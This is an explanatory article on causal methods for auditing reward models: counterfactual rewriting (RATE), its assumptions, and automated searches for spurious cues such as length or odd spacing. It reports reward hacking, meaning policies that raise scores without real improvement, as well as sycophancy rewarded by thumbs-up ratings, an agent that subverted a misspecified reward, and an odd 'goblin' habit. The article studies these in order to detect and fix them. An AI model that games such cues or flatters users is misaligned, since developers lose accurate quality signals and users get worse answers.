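# Finding which features reward models rely on: causal methods

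## Reward models, misleading cues and causal effects

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that scores a response to a prompt with a single number. The score is meant to predict which response people would prefer. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one of three kinds of post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The other two are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF covers qualities such as tone and helpfulness, which can't be checked this way. It remains in use. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026),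 an open recipe for post-training, takes its rewards from a publicly available reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B.

A reward model outputs a score without an explanation, so a high score may reflect accuracy, length, or agreement with the user. A feature here is any describable property of a response, and a reward model relies on a feature if changing it, with everything else in the response fixed, changes the score. A spurious cue is a feature that should not affect the score by some stated standard of quality. Because reliance is causal, the methods for detecting it come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates effects from correlations.

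### Learning from comparisons

The training data consist of pairs. A person, or another model standing in for one, reads two responses to the same prompt $x$ and picks the better. Developers then assume that every response has a hidden strength and that the stronger response wins more often, an idea that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

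$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 points gives 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

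If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the rejected response's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. According to Lambert, the usual architecture is a language model with a small added layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number.

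Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that the data can therefore determine the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, but never the absolute score of either. An auditor who wants to know how much a feature affects the score should compare responses to the same prompt.

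Preference labels also contain little information. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a label records which response was preferred but not which of its qualities decided the choice. The model has to infer those qualities from many comparisons, and several explanations may fit the comparisons about equally well.

### How a cue enters the score

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built preference data in which the chosen response tends to contain an irrelevant phrase. Each prompt contained a question and the user's tentative answer. With 80% probability they put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen response, and otherwise at the start of the rejected one. A reward model whose only input was whether a response had this opening would fit the data best by adding $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4 points, to the score of a response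 that had it, because that gap reproduces the 80% win rate. Ten times as many pairs would give the same 1.4 points, estimated more precisely. As Wang and colleagues point out, more data reduces the error that comes from scarce data but doesn't remove a correlation built into the data.

A real reward model reads the whole response, so if it measured correctness perfectly, the opening words would add nothing to its predictions. Because it measures correctness with error, the opening words have predictive value. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this situation. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of the content and the length of the response, and the reward model receives a noisy measurement of quality and an exact measurement of length. Length has no effect on preference in the simulation, but the fitted model still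 gives it positive weight, because length restores some of the information that the noise removed. Using length this way is sound for predicting preferences on similar data. It fails when somebody adds words without adding content, because the model then raises the reward for each extra unit of length even though the quality hasn't changed.

Sometimes the people who label the data favour the cue themselves. Annotators may prefer responses that flatter them, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that a reward signal built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favour agreeable answers. A model trained on such labels has learned people's choices correctly, so the cue is spurious only by a standard from outside the data.

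Testing a reward model on data that resembles its training data can miss the problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using labels computed from ratings of truthfulness (weighted one quarter) and instruction following (three quarters). They then varied the correlation between the two features in the training data. As it rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs with a negative correlation fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Both features were legitimate in this experiment, so the drop reflects only the difficulty of telling them apart. The setting is realistic, since the two features have a correlation of 0.63 across UltraFeedback as a whole.

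### Reward hacking

A misplaced weight would do limited harm in a model that only ranked existing texts. In RLHF the score becomes a target. The training procedure adjusts the language model, which the field calls the policy and writes as $\pi$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities for the same text differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Best-of-N selection uses the reward model without further training. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Either method can select a response for any reason that raises its score. In the resulting responses, called the policy-induced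 distribution, a cue may therefore be common even where the quality that used to accompany it is rare.

Reward hacking is the general term for a score rising without the intended improvement. The problem predates chatbots. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a reinforcement learning agent that subverted its environment because its designers had misspecified the reward. Researchers use the term over-optimisation when pursuing the score first improves true quality and then damages it. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy does get better at earning the score, even on new prompts, but that score was the wrong target.

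Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained proxy reward models on its choices and optimised against the proxies. The gold score rose at first, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and later declined. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty did not measurably raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence. Such a penalty can limit how far the policy moves, but it does not identify which features are misleading.

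More preference data helps, slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the true gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma_R\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma_R$ the spread of true quality and $p$ the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. The limit on data has a simple source: $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and in this model they carry no information about any other. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, the best gain achieved followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fitted that proxy almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact form is less certain than the flatness of the curve. Multiplying the data by 500 raises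 $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The labels in these experiments also came from the gold model itself. Annotators with a taste for flattery would add an error that no quantity of their labels removes.

After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal intended to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". Some of the playful answers that earned reward happened to mention creatures, and in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the signal tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other outputs for the same task. The habit then spread to conversations without the personality, probably in part because model outputs were reused as training examples.

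This comparison gave strong reason to suspect the reward signal, but it used unedited outputs. Two answers to the same task differ in more than a creature's name, and the answer with the goblin may have scored well because it was playful in other ways. Replacing only the goblin with a plain noun and scoring the answer again would show how much the word itself affected the score.

### Two causal questions

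Studies of reward models often conflate the features that affect the model's score with the features that cause people's preferences. The two can differ. A model may reward length that readers do not value, or fail to penalize an error that would have changed their choice.

Experiments can settle the first question, at least in principle, because anyone with access to the reward model can edit a response, score it again and easily repeat this thousands of times. An equally well-controlled experiment on preferences would randomly assign prompts and responses to a representative group of people. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard that as the gold standard, but they observe that preference data usually come from users who type their own prompts and choose between whatever responses appear. Most answers to the second question therefore rely on data already collected and on assumptions about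 how those data were produced.

Statisticians define a causal effect through potential outcomes. Take a feature $W$ that a response either has or lacks. One can conceive of two versions of the response, $Y(1)$ with the feature and $Y(0)$ without it, that are otherwise identical. The effect of the feature on that response is the difference between the two scores, and the average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of this difference over all the prompts and responses under study:

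$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\right]$$

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses this quantity to measure how strongly a reward model responds to a feature. The value depends on the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and responses on which the test runs, so a different set may yield a different number.

A dataset normally contains only one version of a response, either with a given feature or without it. Similarly, doctors cannot observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug. With a reward model, an auditor can write the missing version and score it, which produces a counterfactual pair. Writing that version is difficult because language models told to change one feature often change others too, for example by correcting typos. Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting each response twice.

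Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both the feature and the outcome, so their correlation misstates the feature's effect on the outcome. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics, which draw answers full of jargon, and are also more likely than other users to prefer such answers. Anyone who pools the data without knowing who the users were will overestimate how much jargon would please a layperson.

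A causal graph shows assumptions about what causes what, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a graph of ordinary reward modelling in which the predicted reward has arrows from the factors that should determine it and also from factors that should not, such as length and style. Testing whether a reward model relies on length means testing whether there is an arrow from length to the predicted reward.

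### A worked example: long and short responses

A hypothetical reward model gives 2 points for a correct response and nothing for length. An auditor who does not know this uses it to score 100 long responses, of which 80 are correct, and 100 short ones, of which 40 are correct.

| | Long responses | Short responses | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80, at 2 points each | 40, at 2 points each | 0 |
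| Incorrect | 20, at 0 points each | 60, at 0 points each | 0 |
| Average score | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The long responses score 0.8 points higher on average than the short ones, entirely because more of them are correct. Correctness adds 2 points, and 80% of the long responses are correct compared with 40% of the short ones, so the difference is 2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.8. Long and short responses score the same when both are correct or both are incorrect. Padding any of the 200 responses without changing its correctness would not change its score, so the average treatment effect of length is 0.

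The causal graph might contain a third factor, such as how well the writer knew the subject, with arrows to both length and correctness. Of these two, only correctness has an arrow to the score. The raw comparison then includes an association between length and score that runs from length back to the writer's knowledge, then forward through correctness to the score. Holding correctness fixed blocks this path.

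This adjustment works because correctness is the only other thing that matters here and the auditor has recorded it. If the model also penalised typos, and the short responses had more of them, the comparison within each row would be misleading too. The method also needs overlap, meaning that the data include every combination required for a comparison. If every long response were correct and every short one incorrect, there would be nothing to compare within either row. Comparing a response with an edited version avoids both problems if the edit changes only the length.

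Reber and colleagues created the same kind of misleading correlation in a test of a real reward model. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, which should not itself affect the score. These reviews then scored lower on average, and the apparent penalty for beginning with a vowel grew with the proportion of misspelt words.

The numbers in the table can also mislead us about what people prefer. If long responses are paired with short ones at random, and readers choose the correct response whenever only one is correct, the long response wins in 48% of pairs and the short one in 8%. In the other 44%, both are correct or both are wrong. Long responses therefore win six out of seven of the pairs that correctness decides, even though no reader cared about length. A new reward model trained on those choices, with an imperfect measure of correctness, could well learn to reward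 length, and a test with edited responses would then find a positive effect.

An auditor first uses edited responses to test suspected features. The auditor then searches for features that nobody has listed and examines existing preference data, including whether a feature's link to preference holds across sources. Next, the auditor judges each dependence against a stated standard, repairs the faults and checks the repaired model by optimising against it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) covers part of this sequence on a small scale. It drew six suspected cues from 50 pairs of responses, using counterfactual tests as a filter. For the repair, it fine-tuned reward models on pairs in which GPT-4o had written a cue into the rejected response.

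## Measuring one feature's effect by rewriting responses

Editing a response and rescoring it is a fair test of a feature only if the edit changes nothing else. Researchers once had to choose between simple local edits and paying people to write alternative texts, according to *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023). That paper instead prompted a language model to change one concept in a text while holding confounding concepts fixed, and estimated how 24 such changes affected the predictions of five models. Reber and colleagues adapted the idea to reward models in RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators).

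### The procedure

1. Define the feature precisely enough that a reader could say whether any given response has it. A feature that comes in degrees, such as length, needs a cut-off.
2. Assemble the audit distribution and label each response as having the feature or lacking it.
3. Write an instruction for the rewriter. For sentiment, Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make a response positive or negative, "but change *nothing* else".
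4. Have the rewriter produce the counterfactual, which is the same response with the feature switched.
5. Score both versions under the same prompt, and subtract the score without the feature from the score with it.
6. Average the differences. If there are $n$ of them with standard deviation $s$, a 95% confidence interval extends about $1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$ on either side of the average.

For example, 400 differences with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 give an interval from 0.3 to 0.7. The formula assumes independent responses, so an auditor with several responses to each prompt should first average the differences within each prompt. The interval accounts only for chance in which responses were sampled. If the rewriter also tidies every text, the estimate will be wrong, and a larger sample will narrow the interval without correcting the error.

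The wording of the instruction determines which feature the test measures. Reber and colleagues compare asking a model to make a response more helpful with asking it to do so by adding relevant information or clarification. The longer request is clearer but describes a narrower feature. They recommend drafting an instruction, reading the rewrites it produces and revising it, because some failures are hard to foresee. For instance, when a response was itself a question, GPT-4o often answered the question instead of rewriting it, so they had to add an instruction forbidding this.

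Reward models also use different scales. One model in the study scored film reviews between about −5 and −8, while another gave most texts a score between 0 and 0.2. To compare models, the researchers divide each effect by the spread of the scores, which gives a standardised measure called Cohen's $d$.

### Which responses to average over

The average treatment effect covers every response in the audit distribution. An auditor may care more about the responses that already have the feature, or about those that lack it. Statisticians call these averages the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) and on the untreated (ATU), terms that come from medical trials:

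$$\mathrm{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1\right]$$

$$\mathrm{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0\right]$$

The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is the average drop in reward from removing the feature from responses that have it. The average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) is the average rise in reward from adding the feature to responses that lack it. The overall average treatment effect (ATE) is the average of the two, weighted by the number of responses in each group.

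Suppose bulleted lists appear mostly in answers to how-to questions, where they raise the score by 1 point, and adding a list to any other answer raises it by only 0.2. If 20 of 100 responses have lists, the ATE is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. If 80 have them, the ATE is 0.84. The reward model is the same in both cases, so an ATE is hard to interpret without knowing the make-up of the sample.

The ATU is usually better for predicting what a language model might learn to add during training, since it measures how much the reward changes when the feature is added to responses that lack it. The ATT is useful to an auditor who wants to know how much a feature contributes to the rewards of responses that already have it. Reber and colleagues found that the three averages can differ substantially for real reward models, as they did for helpfulness.

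### Why one rewrite is not enough

One of the misspelt film reviews in the vowel test by Reber and colleagues began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to start with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, which nobody had asked it to do, and the score rose to −5.6. The vowel's estimated effect is the score with it minus the score without it, −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, but the typos caused that difference.

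RATE sends the rewritten review back to the rewriter with the opposite instruction. The new version starts with a vowel again, still has correct spelling, and scores −5.6. RATE compares the scores of the two rewritten versions and leaves out the original score, which gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. A second review started with a consonant and had no added typos, so a single rewrite caused little error.

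| | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel, with typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Average | | | | −1.0 | −0.05 |

In symbols, let $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ be the rewritten version of response $y$ with the feature set to $w$, where 1 means present and 0 absent. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, RATE computes for each response

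$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ has the feature} \\ R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } y \text{ lacks it} \end{cases}$$

The average of $\delta$ over responses with the feature estimates the ATT, the average over responses without it estimates the ATU, and the average over all responses estimates the ATE. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses the same protocol to build the pairs for its tests of style and flattery.

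Some algebra shows when the second rewrite matters. Let $c_1$ be the average rise in score from the original to the twice-rewritten version among responses with the feature, and $c_0$ the same rise among responses without it. Then

$$\text{ATE from one rewrite} = \text{ATE from two} + P(W{=}0)\,c_0 - P(W{=}1)\,c_1$$

If the groups are the same size and the rewriter improves both equally, the last two terms cancel and one rewrite gives the same ATE as two. The ATT would still be too low and the ATU too high. In the table above, the typos were all in one group, so $c_1$ is 2.0 and $c_0$ is 0.1. The ATE from one rewrite is therefore off by almost a full point.

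An auditor can therefore look for unintended changes by comparing the scores of the originals with those of the twice-rewritten versions. The scores should match if the rewriter changed only the feature. Reber and colleagues rewrote responses from HH-RLHF, a public set of chatbot dialogues, twice for sentiment and found that the distribution of scores shifted visibly.

### What RATE assumes

The method works if the side effects of rewriting cancel. Reber and colleagues give two conditions under which this happens. They divide the properties of a response into the feature $W$, the properties $Z$ that rewriting never alters (such as the topic), and the properties $\xi$ that it may alter (such as spelling).

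Their first assumption is that rewrite errors do not depend on direction. The properties a rewrite can alter follow the same distribution after every rewrite, whether the rewriter was adding the feature or removing it. A rewriter that always fixes typos satisfies this assumption, as does one that fixes them at random with equal probability in both directions.

The other assumption is that the errors have an additive effect on the reward:

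$$R = R_{W,Z}(X,W,Z) + R_{\xi}(X,\xi)$$

Correct spelling must add the same number of points whether or not the feature is present. The expected value of $R_\xi$ is then the same for both rewritten versions and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving only the difference due to $W$, which is the effect the auditor wants.

Reber and colleagues prove from these assumptions that RATE's estimates of the ATE, ATT and ATU are unbiased, and that their error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the sample size $n$ grows. The proof also requires bounded rewards, independently drawn examples, and some responses of each kind. They present the theorem as showing that imperfect rewrites can yield a correct causal estimate. It does not establish that a particular rewriter and reward model meet the conditions, so an auditor has to look for evidence of that separately.

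### How the assumptions fail

Suppose a feature earns 1 point in text without typos and 0 points in text with them. Half of the original responses have typos, in equal proportion among those with and without the feature, so the true average effect is 0.5. If the rewriter removes every typo, RATE compares only clean texts and estimates the effect as 1. Adding more responses would not correct this error, because the feature's effect depends on spelling, which violates the additivity assumption.

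A single rewrite does better in this case, though it is still wrong. Suppose that typos have no other effect on the score and that half of the responses have the feature. Removing the feature from the responses that have it lowers the score by 0.5 on average, which is correct because the comparison uses the original texts. Adding it to the others always produces a clean text with the feature and raises the score by 1, so the combined estimate is 0.75. Two rewrites are not always more accurate than one, because they measure the feature's effect in text that the rewriter has already polished. That may be acceptable for auditing a chatbot that rarely misspells anything, but not for studying text written by people.

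A rewriter may also make different mistakes when adding a feature than when removing it. *RewardExplainer* adds suspected features to low-scoring responses and removes them from high-scoring ones. In one of its experiments, 65% of the additions raised the score and 59% of the removals lowered it. The rewriter may have handled removals less well, or the reward model may have responded less to them, so an auditor should check a sample of rewrites of each kind.

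A second rewrite may not restore information that the first removed. In one sample from Reber and colleagues, a helpful summary of treatment options for anxiety scored 0.164. Asked for a less helpful version, GPT-4o wrote "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. No rewriter could have recovered the lost medical content from those five words, and when asked to make them more helpful, GPT-4o wrote a request for more details, which scored 0.040. RATE's estimate for this response is therefore 0.040 − 0.047 = −0.007, as if helpfulness slightly lowered the score, even though the original scored 0.117 higher than the unhelpful version.

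The formal version of the first assumption also rules out changes that build up with each rewrite. Some rewriters, for example, may make a text slightly more formal each time. RATE always compares a text rewritten once with a text rewritten twice. If the second rewrite adds $d$ points to the reward, the ATT is too high by $d$ and the ATU is too low by $d$. These errors cancel in the ATE when the sample is balanced, so an unexpected gap between the ATT and the ATU is worth investigating.

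### Tests where the answer is known

Nobody knows the true effect of most features on a real reward model. Reber and colleagues therefore built tests in which they knew the effect or knew that it should stay constant.

In the vowel test, which used the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the estimate from one rewrite became more negative as the share of misspelt words rose, much like the raw comparison. RATE's estimate stayed near zero throughout. This is strong evidence that a second rewrite removes the kind of error it was designed to remove. But the test is a favourable case, because GPT-4o corrects typos almost every time and the first letter of a review is easy to change.

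Another test replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to judge whether a text is positive or negative. Its score should depend on sentiment and hardly on length. Reber and colleagues drew samples of about 9,000 film reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. In the first sample, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The raw comparison showed a larger effect of length as the correlation grew, while both rewriting methods put the effect near zero. The estimate from one rewrite drifted downwards as the correlation grew, but RATE's did not.

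They ran a similar test on ArmoRM, an open reward model, with 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, complexity and other qualities. They expected helpfulness to raise the score by some unknown amount that should not depend on how often helpful responses were also complex. The raw estimate rose as helpfulness and complexity became more correlated. The estimates from one and two rewrites stayed nearly constant, and the estimate from two rewrites was steadier. This result is weaker evidence than the vowel test because an estimate can stay constant and still be wrong.

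### Results on real reward models

Reber and colleagues then used leading open reward models to compare RATE with the raw difference in average scores. The responses came from film reviews, HelpSteer and ELI5, a collection of long answers to questions. The raw difference gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment.

The result for length is the most important, because developers have put considerable effort into removing length bias. NCSOFT built one of the models in the study to correct several supposed biases of FsfairX, including a preference for long responses. The improvement looked large in raw averages but smaller under RATE, which also suggested that NCSOFT's model might have started to penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent length bias may come from the naive comparison, which mixes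 the effect of length with that of the other merits of long answers.

This conclusion depends on how GPT-4o lengthened and shortened the answers. The prompt did not specify what the extra words should contain. In the published samples, GPT-4o often lengthened an answer by explaining its points more fully and shortened one by dropping details, so "length" in this experiment includes some content. The experiment shows that raw averages can greatly exaggerate length bias. A test that added only repetition could give a different result, so we can't conclude that padding has no effect on reward models' scores.

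### Checking the rewrites

The most basic check is whether the rewriter made the requested change. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, tested 17 features proposed by a language model. They asked GPT-5 mini whether each feature was present before and after rewriting. It found 16 of the features in more than 91% of their rewritten responses. The exception was a style of long, multi-sentence bullet points, which it found in 29.7% of the originals and 77.3% of the rewrites, an increase of only 48 percentage points. If the score responds only to the presence of the feature, the average change in score would be about half the true effect.

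It is harder to verify that nothing else changed. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy told the rewriter to make minimal edits, to keep the length, style and tone about the same, and to leave existing mistakes alone unless the requested change required otherwise. The last instruction matters because, to save money, they rewrote each response only once and used the original as the version without the feature. Any mistakes the rewriter corrected would therefore count as part of the feature's effect.

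They then had GPT-5 mini grade each pair from 1 to 10 on whether the two versions differed only in the intended feature, and the great majority scored 9 or 10. In a separate check, a language model had to guess the feature from pairs alone, and most guesses were essentially correct. These checks can catch careless rewriting, but they may miss small side effects that a reward model still responds to. GPT-5 mini was also one of the rewriters, so it sometimes graded its own rewrites.

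An effect that appears with several rewriters is less likely to come from one model's style. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as rewriters and found that the changes in score were positively correlated between each pair. But language models share many habits, such as correcting typos, so agreement between rewriters cannot rule out an error they all make. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy acknowledge that their features may not be completely separate from other changes.

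A control edit helps show whether a score responds to the feature or to editing in general. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) studied language models that answer questions, not reward models, but the problem is the same. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, the model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed in 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrases, a reader could easily have concluded that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

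Yang and colleagues recommend paraphrasing the text so that about the same proportion changes as in the edit under test, then statistically comparing the two changes on each example. When they applied this method to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method still detected a clear gender bias in a task of guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

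Their example used the share of answers that changed in either direction, which rises with any kind of instability. An average of score differences is less vulnerable because random rises and falls tend to cancel, though systematic improvements still shift it. To check for such a shift, an auditor can paraphrase each response without changing the feature and see whether the average score changes. If paraphrasing alone raises the score by 0.3, a 0.3 rise after a single rewrite that adds the feature is no evidence that the feature matters.

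None of these checks replaces reading a random sample of the rewrites. In one HH-RLHF dialogue, the response asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square. Reber and colleagues found that two rewrites for sentiment changed this to ask about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". The original had no clear sentiment to reverse, so the measured effect has no clear meaning. Reber and colleagues advise auditors to look for such cases and to use datasets in which the feature makes sense for every response.

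Rewriting is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o, roughly a tenth of a cent per rewrite. At that price an auditor can afford two rewrites, several rewriters and a set of paraphrases. Paying people to read samples will probably cost more than the computing. An auditor who finds a fault can also reuse the pairs as training data to fix it.

### Features that cannot be changed alone

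Making a response more helpful also changes what it says, and adding a checklist also adds words. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) raises the general concern that changing one feature of a text can also change its topic and meaning. Yang and colleagues describe every textual edit as a compound treatment, which combines the intended change with the particular words used to make it. The feature then has no single effect, because different ways of expressing it may receive different scores.

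A narrower definition of the feature sometimes solves the problem. An auditor interested in length can test repetition and added detail with separate rewriting instructions. If the reward model scores responses higher for added detail but not for repetition, calling this a length bias would be misleading. To test the effect of a checklist, the auditor can compare the version containing it with one that gives the same steps in ordinary sentences. Both versions are longer than the original, so the difference between their scores reflects the format.

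Sometimes one feature causes another, and the auditor has to decide whether the second should change too. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generated artificial CVs, medical posts and workplace interviews from explicit causal models. In the CVs, for example, a person's gender could affect their education and work experience. When the researchers changed one concept, they updated the concepts it affected before GPT-4o wrote the new text. This gave them a reference value for the effect, which they used to test how well other methods could estimate it.

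Counterfactuals that a language model wrote by editing the text had an average error of 0.55, where 0 is perfect. The best alternative had an error of 0.34. It searched existing texts for the one most similar to the original that had the desired value of the concept. In earlier work on short restaurant reviews, which used counterfactuals written by people as the reference, language model edits had done better than this kind of search. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which may not match how the data arose.

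Their study covers classifiers and artificial texts, so its error rates do not apply to reward models. Its reference values also include the indirect effects of a change, whereas reliance, as defined for reward models, is the effect of changing one feature while everything else is held fixed. An auditor who wants to know what happens when people write longer answers would include the extra content that usually comes with length, but would exclude it to test whether the reward model favors length itself. The rewriting instruction needs to specify whether to add that content.

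When no edit can isolate a feature, the remaining option is to adjust statistically for the rest of the text. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple estimates can be badly biased because the same text carries both the feature under test and the other properties to adjust for. The paper proposes a correction that separates the two.

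*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) treats the feature of interest as the focal language and everything else in the text as non-focal language, which the analyst must represent in some measurable form. The representation needs fidelity, meaning it captures the parts of the text that affect the outcome, and overlap, meaning texts with and without the feature remain comparable. Adding detail can improve fidelity but reduce overlap, because a very detailed representation may reveal whether the feature is present, leaving no comparable texts. The paper provides measures of how sensitive an estimate is to what the representation omits. Without these measures, an auditor could easily mistake the effect of the surrounding text for the effect of the feature.

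## Searching for features nobody has listed

A rewriting test can measure only the features that someone thought to test. For example, Skywork-V2-8B, which led a standard ranking of reward models in early 2026, often scores a response higher when it has three spaces between words, which few auditors would think to try. To find such features, an auditor first collects candidates, usually by comparing high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones. This comparison reveals only correlations, so the auditor then intervenes by rewriting responses to test each candidate. Many candidates fail this test.

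Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) show in *UNMASK* how large the gap between correlation and causal effect can be. They had a language model propose patterns in text, each written as a short program that returns true or false, then looked for patterns associated with particular labels. In two sentiment datasets, they found words that raised the odds of a label about fivefold on average. They could test 13 of these words by removing them while preserving the sentiment. The classifier's predictions moved by less than one percentage point on average, and none of the 13 effects was significant. The classifier apparently relied on the sentiment rather than on any one of the words.

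In a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, 9 of 10 patterns passed the test on one classifier but only 6 passed on another trained on the same data. An auditor therefore can't tell from correlations in the data which patterns a given model uses.

### Proposing, testing and varying candidates

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy automated the search for a reward model's biases, using only the model's scores and not its internals. They define a bias as a feature that raises the average score but that a judge dislikes. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stood in for people and compared versions of a response with and without the feature. A feature counts as disliked if its win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the version with the feature, is below 50%.

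The search runs separately for each topic:

1. Language models write prompts on the topic, such as requests for a how-to guide.
2. Six open language models of different sizes answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
3. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. After merging near-duplicates, the search starts with 64 candidates.
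4. A rewriter adds each feature to a sample of answers, which gives its effect on the score and its win rate with the judge.
5. The search keeps up to 16 of the best candidates, and a language model writes four variations of each. Steps 4 and 5 then repeat, for five rounds of testing and about 320 candidates in all.
6. The last ten or so candidates go through a stricter test on new prompts, with three rewriters.

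In step 3, Wang and colleagues did not mention reward models to the language model, because it might then have listed biases it had read about. They also reversed the scores and asked it for features of the answers that now looked worse, to get it to list features that people would dislike.

Step 5 looks for features that add more to the score and have a lower win rate. Suppose feature A adds 2 points and has a win rate of 40%, B adds 1 point and has a win rate of 10%, and C adds 0.8 points and has a win rate of 30%. C is worse than B on both measures, so the search can drop it. No candidate beats A or B on both measures, so they are on the Pareto frontier. The search keeps the candidates on or closest to this frontier.

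Repeated variation seemed to help. With the total held at 320 candidates, five rounds gave better results than three, and three better than one. But Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any results to compare.

### New biases in Skywork-V2-8B

The search produced 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics. In a final test on unseen prompts, 13 candidates significantly raised the reward model's score, the judge significantly disfavored 12, and 10 met both conditions.

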